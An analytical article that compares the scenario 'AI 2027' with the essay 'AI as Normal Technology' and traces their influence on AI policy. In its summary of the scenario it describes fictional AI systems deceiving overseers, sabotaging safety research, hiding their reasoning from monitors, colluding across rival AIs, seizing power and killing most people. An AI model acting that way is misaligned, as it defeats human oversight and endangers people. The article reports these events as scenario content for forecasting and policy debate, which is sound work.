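# AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology": how two accounts of AI's future competed for policymakers' attention

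## Two accounts of AI's future, published twelve days apart

*AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology", both published in the United States in April 2025, are long texts about how artificial intelligence (AI) will develop and affect society. *AI 2027* is a scenario that reads like a history of the next few years, in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than any human. "AI as Normal Technology" is an essay that predicts AI will matter the way electricity or the internet did, and will take decades to do so, as they did. Officials working on AI policy in 2025 and 2026 therefore had two opposite forecasts to consider.

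In *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predict that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. They then tell the story of a fictional American company whose AI systems automate its research, with two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown". They say they aimed for accuracy and were not making recommendations. In November 2025 they added a note about the title, explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI at publication, but that their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later.

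The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo directs, published AI 2027. In 2021, Kokotajlo had written a forecast of how AI would develop up to 2026. OpenAI hired him a year later, and he broke with the company in mid-2024 and founded the project, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. His co-authors are Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI safety advocacy group; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who works on chip forecasts; and the blogger Scott Alexander. The other four wrote the content and Alexander rewrote it to be engaging, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. Most of the project's funding comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, and one major individual donor.

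"AI as Normal Technology" followed on 15 April, though its citation line gives 14 April. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay, which Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, wrote with Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there. The two had already written *AI Snake Oil*, a sceptical book about AI products. "AI as Normal Technology" describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and argues that this does not require drastic policy. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later summarised their argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, they argue, and a long causal chain connects a new capability in a laboratory to its effect on society. Individuals, firms and governments can therefore intervene at many points, and have less reason to worry about how fast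 capabilities grow.

"AI as Normal Technology" was not a reply to AI 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor say the timing was a coincidence and that their publication date was set by a Knight Institute symposium on AI and democratic freedoms, which the institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists for 10 and 11 April.

Members of both teams said they had not expected the audience they got, in a joint statement of November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues' *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the AI 2027 website and 166,000 had watched a single podcast interview about the scenario, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Narayanan and Kapoor give no such figures for their essay, but they call it the most influential thing either of them had done. They renamed their newsletter after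 it and began turning it into a book. By September 2025, three *New York Times* opinion pieces had discussed the essay at length in a single month, one of them co-written by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. All of this shows attention from the press and the public, but it is weak evidence of attention from governments.

### The terms of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work humans do. Because people use the term loosely, the two teams adopted a stricter one, "strong AGI", when they wrote together in the magazine Asterisk. It refers to systems that match top humans at learning, adapting, working on their own and coordinating with one another, and that do the work faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans across almost all tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that this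 concept, as people usually frame it, is coherent.

The path from AGI to superintelligence depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI, so progress accelerates. If this happens quickly, the result is a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within months or a few years. The AI Futures Project expects this phase to last about one year. Both teams accept that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to automate their own research. "AI 2027" predicts that explosive growth in capability will follow, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks outside the laboratory that no improvement in an AI system's design can remove, such as the need for real-world data.

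Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use by people, firms and institutions, as distinct from its release. A company can put a new feature in front of hundreds of millions of users overnight, and most of them may ignore it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast slow change because of this gap between release and use, so their forecast would hold even if AI improved rapidly. They call AI "normal" without expecting it to stop improving soon.

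An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer cannot take the parameters back once they are published. Someone who fears an uncontrollable superintelligence therefore has a reason to restrict such releases, while someone who fears that a handful of companies will own AI has a reason to encourage them.

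### How the texts became a pair

Three weeks after Kapoor's essay came out, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation hosted an online debate between him and Lifland, of *AI 2027*, which MacKenzie had announced in *Live Debate* for 6 May 2025. According to the newsletter essay *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Kapoor argued that AI excels at some work and is very limited at other work, and that industries would need decades to reorganise around it. Lifland granted that this was plausible but thought it much likelier that the recent pace of progress would continue and soon produce an AI remote worker far faster than any person.

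Journalists also paired the two texts. In June, Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) used Kokotajlo's scenario to introduce the essay's argument. Joshua Rothman contrasted the texts in *The New Yorker*. By September, Narayanan and Kapoor were responding to attempts to find a position halfway between the two texts. They advised against this because they saw each text as a coherent worldview with its own account of cause and effect, and thought a mixture risked contradicting itself. They added that if they turn out to be wrong, they will probably be wrong about their whole worldview.

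Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in "AI as Normal Technology" that defences against one future can make the other more dangerous. Licences for powerful models, for instance, might help to contain a superintelligence, but they would also concentrate the market in a few firms and so worsen the risks of a normal technology. If they are right, officials cannot simply choose a compromise between the two accounts, and have some reason to care which is closer to the truth.

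"Circumstances seem to have cast us as foils," Alexander wrote in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's long rebuttal of the essay. He said the public had come to see Narayanan and Kapoor as the people who think AI will be slow and the AI 2027 team as the people who think it will be fast, which he considered only a slight simplification. He thought the main disagreement was over recursive self-improvement, which his team expected to take hold within two to ten years. He also considered Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies", because so many of their policy proposals matched his own team's.

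Narayanan and Kapoor were equally cordial but less satisfied with the exchange. They replied that Alexander had mostly talked past them, since the loop he treated as decisive hardly figures in their argument. The AI 2027 team kept asking them what the world would look like in 2035 or 2045, and considered their refusal to say a flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor thought such year-by-year forecasting made sense only to someone who already held the other worldview. They also saw themselves as the challengers. They wrote that the superintelligence view had come to dominate discussion of AI so much that people steeped in it might not notice that a coherent alternative existed.

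Alexander's rebuttal gives some evidence against this. He estimates that papers at the major AI conferences on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment (AI that pursues ends its makers did not intend, with disastrous results) by at least ten to one. He also counted the laws then in force that dealt with catastrophic misalignment and found none. Both sides may well be right, because a view can dominate discussion among people who follow AI closely without being reflected in any law.

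### What counts as influence on government

Traction here means influence on officials, and it comes at three levels. Officials may name a text, or they may use its ideas with or without naming it. At the third level, evidence links the text to a decision and gives reason to think officials would otherwise have decided differently.

A policymaker's mention of a paper is the easiest sign of attention to establish and the least informative. US Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", meaning Kokotajlo, according to *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a critique on the forum LessWrong that quotes the exchange. This shows that the scenario reached the White House, but not what Vance made of it. The same critic argues that readers broadly take *AI 2027* as a warning about competition with China, when it was meant as a warning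 about AI that nobody can control.

Borrowed ideas are harder to trace, because neither team invented its main ones. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that many people already shared some version of their view. After publication, people in charge of AI strategy in various industries told the pair that they had been thinking along the same lines but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype. The essay gave these people a framework for what they already believed. An official who talks about diffusion may have had the same experience or may never have read the essay, so vocabulary found in only one text is better evidence of influence than a general outlook.

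Influence on decisions is the hardest to trace, because many other things also influence the people who make them. AI companies were themselves making AI 2027's most startling claim. The scenario opens by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. A minister who worries about superintelligence could have got the idea from any of the three.

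Policymakers in Washington also faced pressure from the rivalry with China. On the day in July 2025 that the Trump administration released its 28-page AI plan, a panel disagreed over whether the United States should view AI in terms of that rivalry at all, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Debate AI Strategy and the 'Race' for Global Leadership* (2025). An official's support for racing ahead does not show what that official has read, since one may want to hurry believing that superintelligence is near and China must not get it first, and another believing that AI is an ordinary industry in which America should lead.

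Organised lobbying over AI had intensified by 2026. A news report carried by ArcaMax called Washington "ground zero for an advocacy battle" over AI rules. It said industry and civil society both wanted a national standard but disagreed over whether it should favour speed or safeguards. Axios' *AI optimism collides with public fear* (2026) listed voters' worries about children, power bills and jobs, which people can have without holding a view on superintelligence.

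Interest in "AI as Normal Technology" surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and the model disappointed many users. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, since their argument does not depend on AI progress stalling. Any official who warmed to the essay that month may have been responding more to GPT-5's reception than to the essay itself.

Both teams favour transparency requirements for AI developers, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory incident reports, so a law with these provisions could derive from either text or from neither. The AI 2027 team also had another way to reach officials. It has run a four-hour exercise more than 30 times in which players take roles, such as the Chinese government, and act out the arrival of AGI. AI Futures Project lists congressional staff among past participants. A staffer who took part may have learned more from the exercise than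 from the text, and may never mention either. Crediting one text with a decision therefore requires specific evidence, such as an official's own account of why they acted, or a provision whose wording follows that text and no earlier source.

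## The AI 2027 scenario

The plot of *AI 2027* centers on recursive self-improvement inside one AI company. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the company OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one, and imagine its competitors three to nine months behind. They call the leading Chinese company DeepCent.

### Four agents

By early 2026, OpenBrain uses its model Agent-1 to make algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI. Algorithmic progress means better training methods, which get more capability out of the same chips. In January 2027, Agent-2 raises the pace to three times what it would be without AI. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at building and running experiments, but only as good as a below-average OpenBrain scientist at deciding which ones to run.

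Agent-3 fully automates coding in March 2027. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human programmer working at 30 times normal speed. Research goes only four times as fast as it would without AI, because experiments still take up chips and people still have to choose which ones to run. As Agent-3 learns to make more of these choices, the speedup rises to 10 times in June and 25 times in August. Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human, arrives in September, and the speedup reaches 50 times.

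Two inventions make Agent-3 possible. In the first, OpenBrain lets a model think for a long time, or runs many copies at once, and keeps the best answers. It then trains a new model to reach those answers quickly, and repeats the process. DeepMind used this method to make AlphaGo superhuman at the board game Go. The second changes how models reason. Models in 2025 reasoned at length by writing notes to themselves in English, and each word or word fragment carries only about 17 bits of information. Agent-3 instead passes its raw internal numbers back to itself, which might carry over a thousand times more. People can no longer read its reasoning, which becomes important later in the scenario.

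### What a research multiplier means

Kokotajlo and colleagues call these figures AI R&D progress multipliers. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. At a multiplier of 3, it makes three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one year.

Algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, however. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows at its normal rate. At a multiplier of 1.5, overall progress therefore runs at the average of 1 and 1.5, which is 1.25, and a year holds 15 months of it. The same sum for the later multipliers gives:

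| Point in the story | Multiplier | Algorithmic progress per calendar year | Overall progress per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 18 months | 15 months |
| January 2027 | 3 | 36 months | 24 months |
| March 2027 | 4 | 48 months | 30 months |
| June 2027 | 10 | 120 months | 66 months |
| August 2027 | 25 | 300 months | 156 months |
| September 2027 | 50 | 600 months | 306 months |

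The 2027 multipliers all last well under a year. If each one holds until the next appears, a little over nine years of algorithmic progress happens in the nine months from January to September 2027.

A multiplier describes the speed of research, which stops helping once researchers run out of things to discover. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a training cost that halves every year. At a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before it could fall no further.

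*Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), assigns a multiplier of 5 to a superhuman coder (the story uses 4), 25 to a superhuman AI researcher, 250 to a superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 to full superintelligence. It also estimates how long human researchers with a fixed supply of chips would need to get from each level to the next, with medians of about 4 years for the first step, 19 for the second and 95 for the third. A simulation then applies the rising multipliers, which reduce more than a century of human work to about one year.

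The error bars are very wide. For the last step alone, the 80% range is from 2.4 to 1 million years of human work. If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the median date for superintelligence is April 2028, with an 80% range from June 2027 to beyond 2100. In the race version of the story, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, four months before that median.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier for a superhuman researcher in three ways. Multiplying their guesses for each separate gain gave 417, which felt too high to them. The other two methods gave 26 and 24, so they settled on 25. Those two methods relied on very small surveys of six safety researchers, eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The agreement between 26 and 24 is also weaker evidence than two independent results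 would be, because both include the same estimate, 2.5, for the benefit of making every researcher as good as the best one.

### A theft, a warning and a vote

The US government enters the story in February 2027, when OpenBrain shows it Agent-2. Defense officials care most about the model's hacking ability. Someone raises the idea of nationalising the company, but the President listens to advisers from the tech industry and only adds stricter security terms to OpenBrain's military contract.

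These come too late to stop Chinese agents from using an insider's credentials to copy Agent-2's parameters. The agents take about 4% of the model from each of some 25 servers and finish in under two hours. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in return, but they achieve little because China has already moved much of its computing power to a single hardened site. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. For the rest of the year, anyone in Washington who proposes slowing down hears that DeepCent is only a few months behind.

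Meanwhile, OpenBrain is losing track of its models' goals. It trains them to follow a written specification that includes honesty, but training can reward only what looks honest, except on a narrow range of questions whose answers can be checked. Agent-3 learns to tell its overseers what they want to hear. The problem is worse with Agent-4, whose copies understand that their aims differ from the company's and plan to build a successor, Agent-5, that will serve Agent-4.

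The evidence for this is circumstantial. Copies of Agent-4 do better at some safety research when Agent-3 adds random noise to them, as one would expect if Agent-4 had been sabotaging that research. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also keep picking up thoughts about deception and takeover, though such probes often raise false alarms. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Company leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind.

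In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. America's allies had known almost nothing. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but defined deployment as release outside the company. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company executives and officials to run the project jointly, which must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4.

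It splits 6–4 in both versions of the story. If two members change their minds, humanity survives.

### The race ending and the slowdown ending

In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to protect its own interests. Agent-5 gains power mostly by giving excellent advice. Chinese leaders, now also frightened of misalignment, offer large concessions in exchange for a pause, but the President turns them down because America is winning. In 2028 both countries set up special economic zones where AI directs the factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The American and Chinese systems then arrange a peace treaty that is really a bargain between the two AIs. In mid-2030 the joint successor they designed kills almost everyone with biological weapons because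 people are in the way of its expansion.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the committee votes to stop and reassess. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate and brings in several dozen outside experts. They question isolated copies about Agent-4's past research, and the copies, unable to coordinate their answers, contradict one another. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which must reason in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but its overseers can see when it plots, and they use what they learn to train an aligned successor.

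OpenBrain loses its lead because of the slowdown. To restore it, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending.

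This second future is better but still troubling. America's AI makes a secret deal with China's, which is misaligned and betrays its own government. Around 2030, a bloodless coup planned by the AIs overthrows the Chinese Communist Party, and countries begin joining a world government under obvious American control. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee of executives and officials that controls America's AI ever gives up its power. Kokotajlo and colleagues also think this ending makes optimistic assumptions about how easily researchers could align such systems.

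### How the team made the forecast, and what "2027" meant

The team wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next. They reached an ending, scrapped the draft and started again many times. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending, their best guess at how people might stay in control from the same starting point.

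For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. It also draws on about 25 wargames (role-playing exercises) run by its team, and on comments from over 100 people, including dozens of experts. Wargames and expert comments can reveal implausible steps in the scenario, but they are poor evidence of when events will happen.

Kokotajlo and colleagues admit in their preface that much of the scenario is guesswork. They consider the part up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because AI's effects on AI research begin to compound in 2027. In the scenario, it takes a year to get from a model that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that surpasses all humans at everything, but they think this could plausibly happen five times faster or slower.

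The year in the title of AI 2027 was the one its authors thought most likely for AGI (the mode), while their median estimates at publication were 2028, 2031 and 2031. The mode can fall well before the median when a forecast has a long tail. Someone may think AGI is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year and still expect it after 2030, because the chances for all the later years add up.

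Readers easily missed the distinction, and the team at first did little to clarify it. Several newspapers later confused the figures when they reported changes in the forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* concedes that the team had not reported its new modes and old medians very prominently. An official who remembered only the title "AI 2027" would have thought the date nearer and more certain than the authors did.

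### The dispute over the timelines model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, covers the March 2027 date for a superhuman coder. Under its definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

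Their simpler model uses the "time horizon", a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In early 2025 a leading model could do 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic guessed six weeks.

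Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, that is six years, which points to 2031. But Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that progress would be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. The same 16 doublings would then take about three years, which points to 2028. (The full model also adjusts for cost, for speed and for AI's help with research.)

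On the superexponential curve, each doubling in the length of tasks AI can handle takes a tenth less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, so infinitely many doublings would take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total. On this assumption, AI could handle tasks of any length by the end of 2028, however short the tasks it could do in 2025.

This curve was a main target of the most detailed criticism of the model, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published that June by a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025). Titotal objected that the curve lacked justification and that the forecast hardly depended on how long a task AI could currently do. Lifland at first disputed the second point, then agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very short. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response, reports that its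 author had already run the simulation with the chance of superexponential growth set to about zero, because the assumption looked suspicious.

Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that titotal had found several mistakes in their model, promised to fix most of them and paid a $500 bounty. They kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and Lifland still thought their model was the least bad one available. Titotal replied that people should not base decisions on a model until it has a strong theoretical justification or has matched existing data. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of the critique but argued that in places it demanded too close a match with past data.

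In May 2025, before the critique appeared, Lifland had revised both of the supplement's models, which moved his median for a superhuman coder from 2027 to 2029 in one and from 2028 to 2030 in the other. Titotal thought the revisions answered some objections but not most of them. In December the team disclosed that a coding error in the second model had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. In one worked example, the code produced a multiplier of 3.06 instead of 1.87. The error had shifted the median by about nine months. The team also replaced a graph on the scenario's website because its curve had not been properly generated from the model. That same month it published a new model, which put full automation of coding roughly three to five years later than the original had, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

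Titotal's critique seriously weakens the idea that a model had calculated the year 2027. But Lifland and Jurkovic had not relied on the models alone. After allowing for factors outside the models, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was already 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028, and a group of professional forecasters who worked with them gave 2033. The critique also has little bearing on the plot, since a company could still face a rival close behind and a model it did not trust if automated coding arrived in 2032. The pace of events after that depends on the research multipliers, for which there is even less evidence.

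### What the scenario asks of officials

After the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the scenario is a forecast, "not a recommendation". They endorse few of the choices in either branch, but on the central choice they think slowing down is better than racing. They left their own proposals for later work. In July 2026 they published *AI 2040*, which calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

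AI 2027 describes many presidential decisions but proposes no legislation or new agency. The President decides whether to nationalise a company, retaliate for a theft, accept a treaty and seize computing power, usually within weeks and on advice from people with a stake in the decision. Readers in government are likely to ask themselves what they would do in the President's place.

The forecast also depends on these decisions. When Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo in May 2025 for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, he was most sceptical about the robot factories. He argued that even a superintelligence would need land and supply chains, and he would bet on five to ten years between a good robot design and large numbers of factories. Kokotajlo expected it to go much faster because governments would cut regulations. He thought a president worried about China would be very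 sympathetic on hearing that the economy could be transformed in one year without regulations or in ten with them. The speed of the story's later chapters therefore depends partly on a guess about how politicians will behave, and politicians who have read the scenario could behave differently.

AI 2027 makes a clear case for slowing down. In the ending where the committee chooses to keep racing, everyone dies. The danger from China is real in the story, but it is also repeatedly used as an excuse to ignore evidence about Agent-4, and Agent-5 later uses it to win more autonomy. China asks for a pause and America refuses. AI 2027's summary concludes that an international race will lead to cutting corners on safety.

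Readers worried about China can find as much support for their concerns in the scenario. Chinese spies infiltrate OpenBrain for years and steal its model. According to the same summary, no American project is on track to be secure against such theft by 2027, and a country left behind faces war, a deal or effective surrender. Even the good ending is an American victory. OpenBrain is able to pause because the United States has more chips, and the government tightens export controls and concentrates computing power in one company. The President successfully pursues a strategy summed up as "We win, they lose" instead of a deal with China.

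The two readings support some of the same policies. Someone who wants to slow down and someone who wants to beat China would both protect model parameters from theft, and both could favour keeping advanced chips out of Chinese hands, since a larger lead leaves more time for safety work. They would disagree about how to use the lead. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain uses the time its lead provides to find out whether it can trust its own AI. An official who took from the story only that America must stay ahead would have no reason to slow down for that work.

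## The essay "AI as Normal Technology"

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, however fast its methods improve. They examine what slows its spread from the laboratory into hospitals, factories and law firms. Almost everything in *AI 2027* follows from the speed of research inside one company, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that speed matters much less to the rest of the world. They argue separately that people can stay in control of very capable AI by limiting its power to act. They present all this as the median outcome, attach no probabilities to it and leave out military AI.

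### Four stages from laboratory to economy

Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their account from diffusion-of-innovations theory, which studies how new technologies spread. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and companies build products with it. Individuals then learn to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and social norms change around them. In slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives each stage an example, a way to measure it and the things that limit its speed.

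| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests of AI) | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test whether a product helps people do their work | Unreliability, and the last stretch of turning a method into a product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | The time people need to learn, and safety |
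| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Benchmarks measure only the methods, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people wrongly treat them as a measure of everything else. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam. But the exam mostly tests recall, which language models are very good at. A lawyer preparing a court filing needs judgment, and reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to test, the less it resembles the work that defines a profession.

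### Faster research and faster learning

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods have improved rapidly. The number of papers doubles in under two years, but they are less sure that new ideas are increasing at the same rate. The field neglected neural networks for decades because other approaches were in fashion, though today's systems depend on them. One design, the transformer, has since dominated for most of a decade. They cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble gaining recognition in fields that publish more papers.

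This is the weakest of the four limits, and the forecast does not depend on it. In his July 2025 rebuttal for the AI Futures Project, Scott Alexander agreed that conformity might one day hold AI research back, but he preferred direct measures of algorithmic progress, which showed the field advancing very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI's share of the research would increase gradually, with no sudden moment of self-improvement. Alexander accepted this too, but argued that gradual change could still be dangerous, comparing it to skiing down the face of Mount Everest.

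Alexander's larger objection was that AI laboratories face few of the obstacles that hospitals do. They are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, and they already use their latest models in their own research. In his team's scenario, the laboratories, the government and the military matter most. A laboratory that built a superintelligence could then use it to remove everyone else's obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

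In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor replied that bottlenecks outside the laboratory would keep recursive self-improvement from leading to superintelligence. They also thought that researchers were nowhere near achieving it, and had recently found that many more unsolved problems stood in the way than they had realised. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened.

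Their reply is a good answer to the idea that a fast-moving laboratory would soon transform the economy. It is a weaker answer to the worry that a laboratory could contain something dangerous before anyone outside had used it, as happens with Agent-4 in AI 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor have since given self-improvement more attention, and now say they take it seriously and want early warning of it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit research organisation, STABL, that will regularly test whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research.

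The next limit is on turning methods into products. Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in computing as a "ladder of generality", on which each rung reduces the programming work needed to make a computer perform a new task. For some tasks, little or none of that work remains. A language model makes a translation application easy to build, and DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself.

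Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which led to better software. But this took over two decades, because a car that makes mistakes can kill someone, so developers could expand the driving only a little at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same in other work where errors have serious consequences and simulation is difficult. Staff also know much about their organisation's work that isn't written down, and organisations may not want to share their data with an AI company. AI might therefore have to learn a complex job separately at each organisation.

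Alexander pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. He inferred that AI takes longer to learn because it is less data-efficient, meaning it learns less from each example. He saw no reason future systems could not match or surpass people at this. ChatGPT already had a few hundred million conversations a day, and he asked how data-efficient it would need to become to learn about society from them.

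Narayanan and Kapoor did not answer this directly. Alexander has a point, since they give no reason to think later systems will need as much experience as current ones. But crashes are rare, so even a car that learned to drive in twenty hours would have to cover a great many miles before anyone could know that it crashed less often than people do. A drug trial has to wait for the patients' bodies to respond, however quickly an AI can interpret the results. Better data efficiency would therefore shorten this stage considerably in some industries and hardly at all in others.

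### How quickly people put AI to use

Narayanan and Kapoor's first evidence that institutions adopt AI slowly came from software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Of the about 50 such uses they had listed, most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used modern methods such as transformers. They think safety is a major reason, because it is harder to foresee how a complicated model will fail.

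The main example in "AI as Normal Technology" is a tool sold by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in testing it had been partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. A hospital that wanted a warning before the diagnosis would not have that information yet.

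Narayanan and Kapoor also thought people were adopting AI more slowly in ordinary work than the headlines suggested. An August 2024 survey by Alexander Bick and colleagues found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. But most used it infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, or about a quarter more output per hour of AI use. Generative AI had reached 40% of adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%, although computers were expensive and people could try a chatbot for free.

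These figures are now out of date. Self-reported use in the United States had reached 62% by May 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts adoption at close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Both figures count users, and Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to counting users without asking how much they use AI and for what.

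Alexander thought that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked only at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest would determine how quickly AI spread. In the 2010s, a hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay a supplier and train its staff, whereas a doctor can now open ChatGPT and ask for advice. Alexander, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. He said that he and his colleagues often typed in a treatment plan and asked whether it had missed anything. He also said that use among legal professionals had reportedly risen from 19% to 79% in one year. His most extreme example was the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in July 2025. Its owner took it down briefly, and after it returned, millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

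In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to this kind of statistic with an American Medical Association survey. It also found that most doctors used AI, but the uses it counted included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor thought second opinions were a sensible use anyway, and pointed out that malpractice law and professional codes still discouraged doctors from handing their decisions over to AI.

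The 76% and the 12% measure different things, so neither refutes the other. Alexander is right that individuals can now adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, which makes the sepsis tool a poor guide to how doctors use chatbots. But if hospitals don't change their staffing, procedures and liability rules, most of the economic effect may still be years away.

Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about why AI seems to spread so fast. They had attributed the impression to a cognitive bias, the tendency to see the change we are living through as bigger than those we have already absorbed. They now think it has a real cause. People who got the internet in the 1990s often used it at work first, then bought a computer and a connection as prices fell, so they learned gradually. A new AI feature reaches everyone at once, and each person must decide immediately whether to use it. Most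 of the time they decide against it, but having to decide makes the change feel rapid.

The last stage, in which organisations and laws adapt, took longest with electricity. The economic historian Paul David showed that electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Electrifying factories brought no great gain in efficiency until owners rearranged whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed hiring and training. They had to learn this by experiment, in one industry after another.

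Alexander thinks AI is easier to fit into existing workplaces than electric motors were, because it resembles a person. A lawyer can consult it as she would a paralegal, without redesigning the office. This is probably his best argument against the comparison with electricity. The argument is weaker where AI does much more than an assistant could, because the firm then has to decide who checks the work and who is liable for it.

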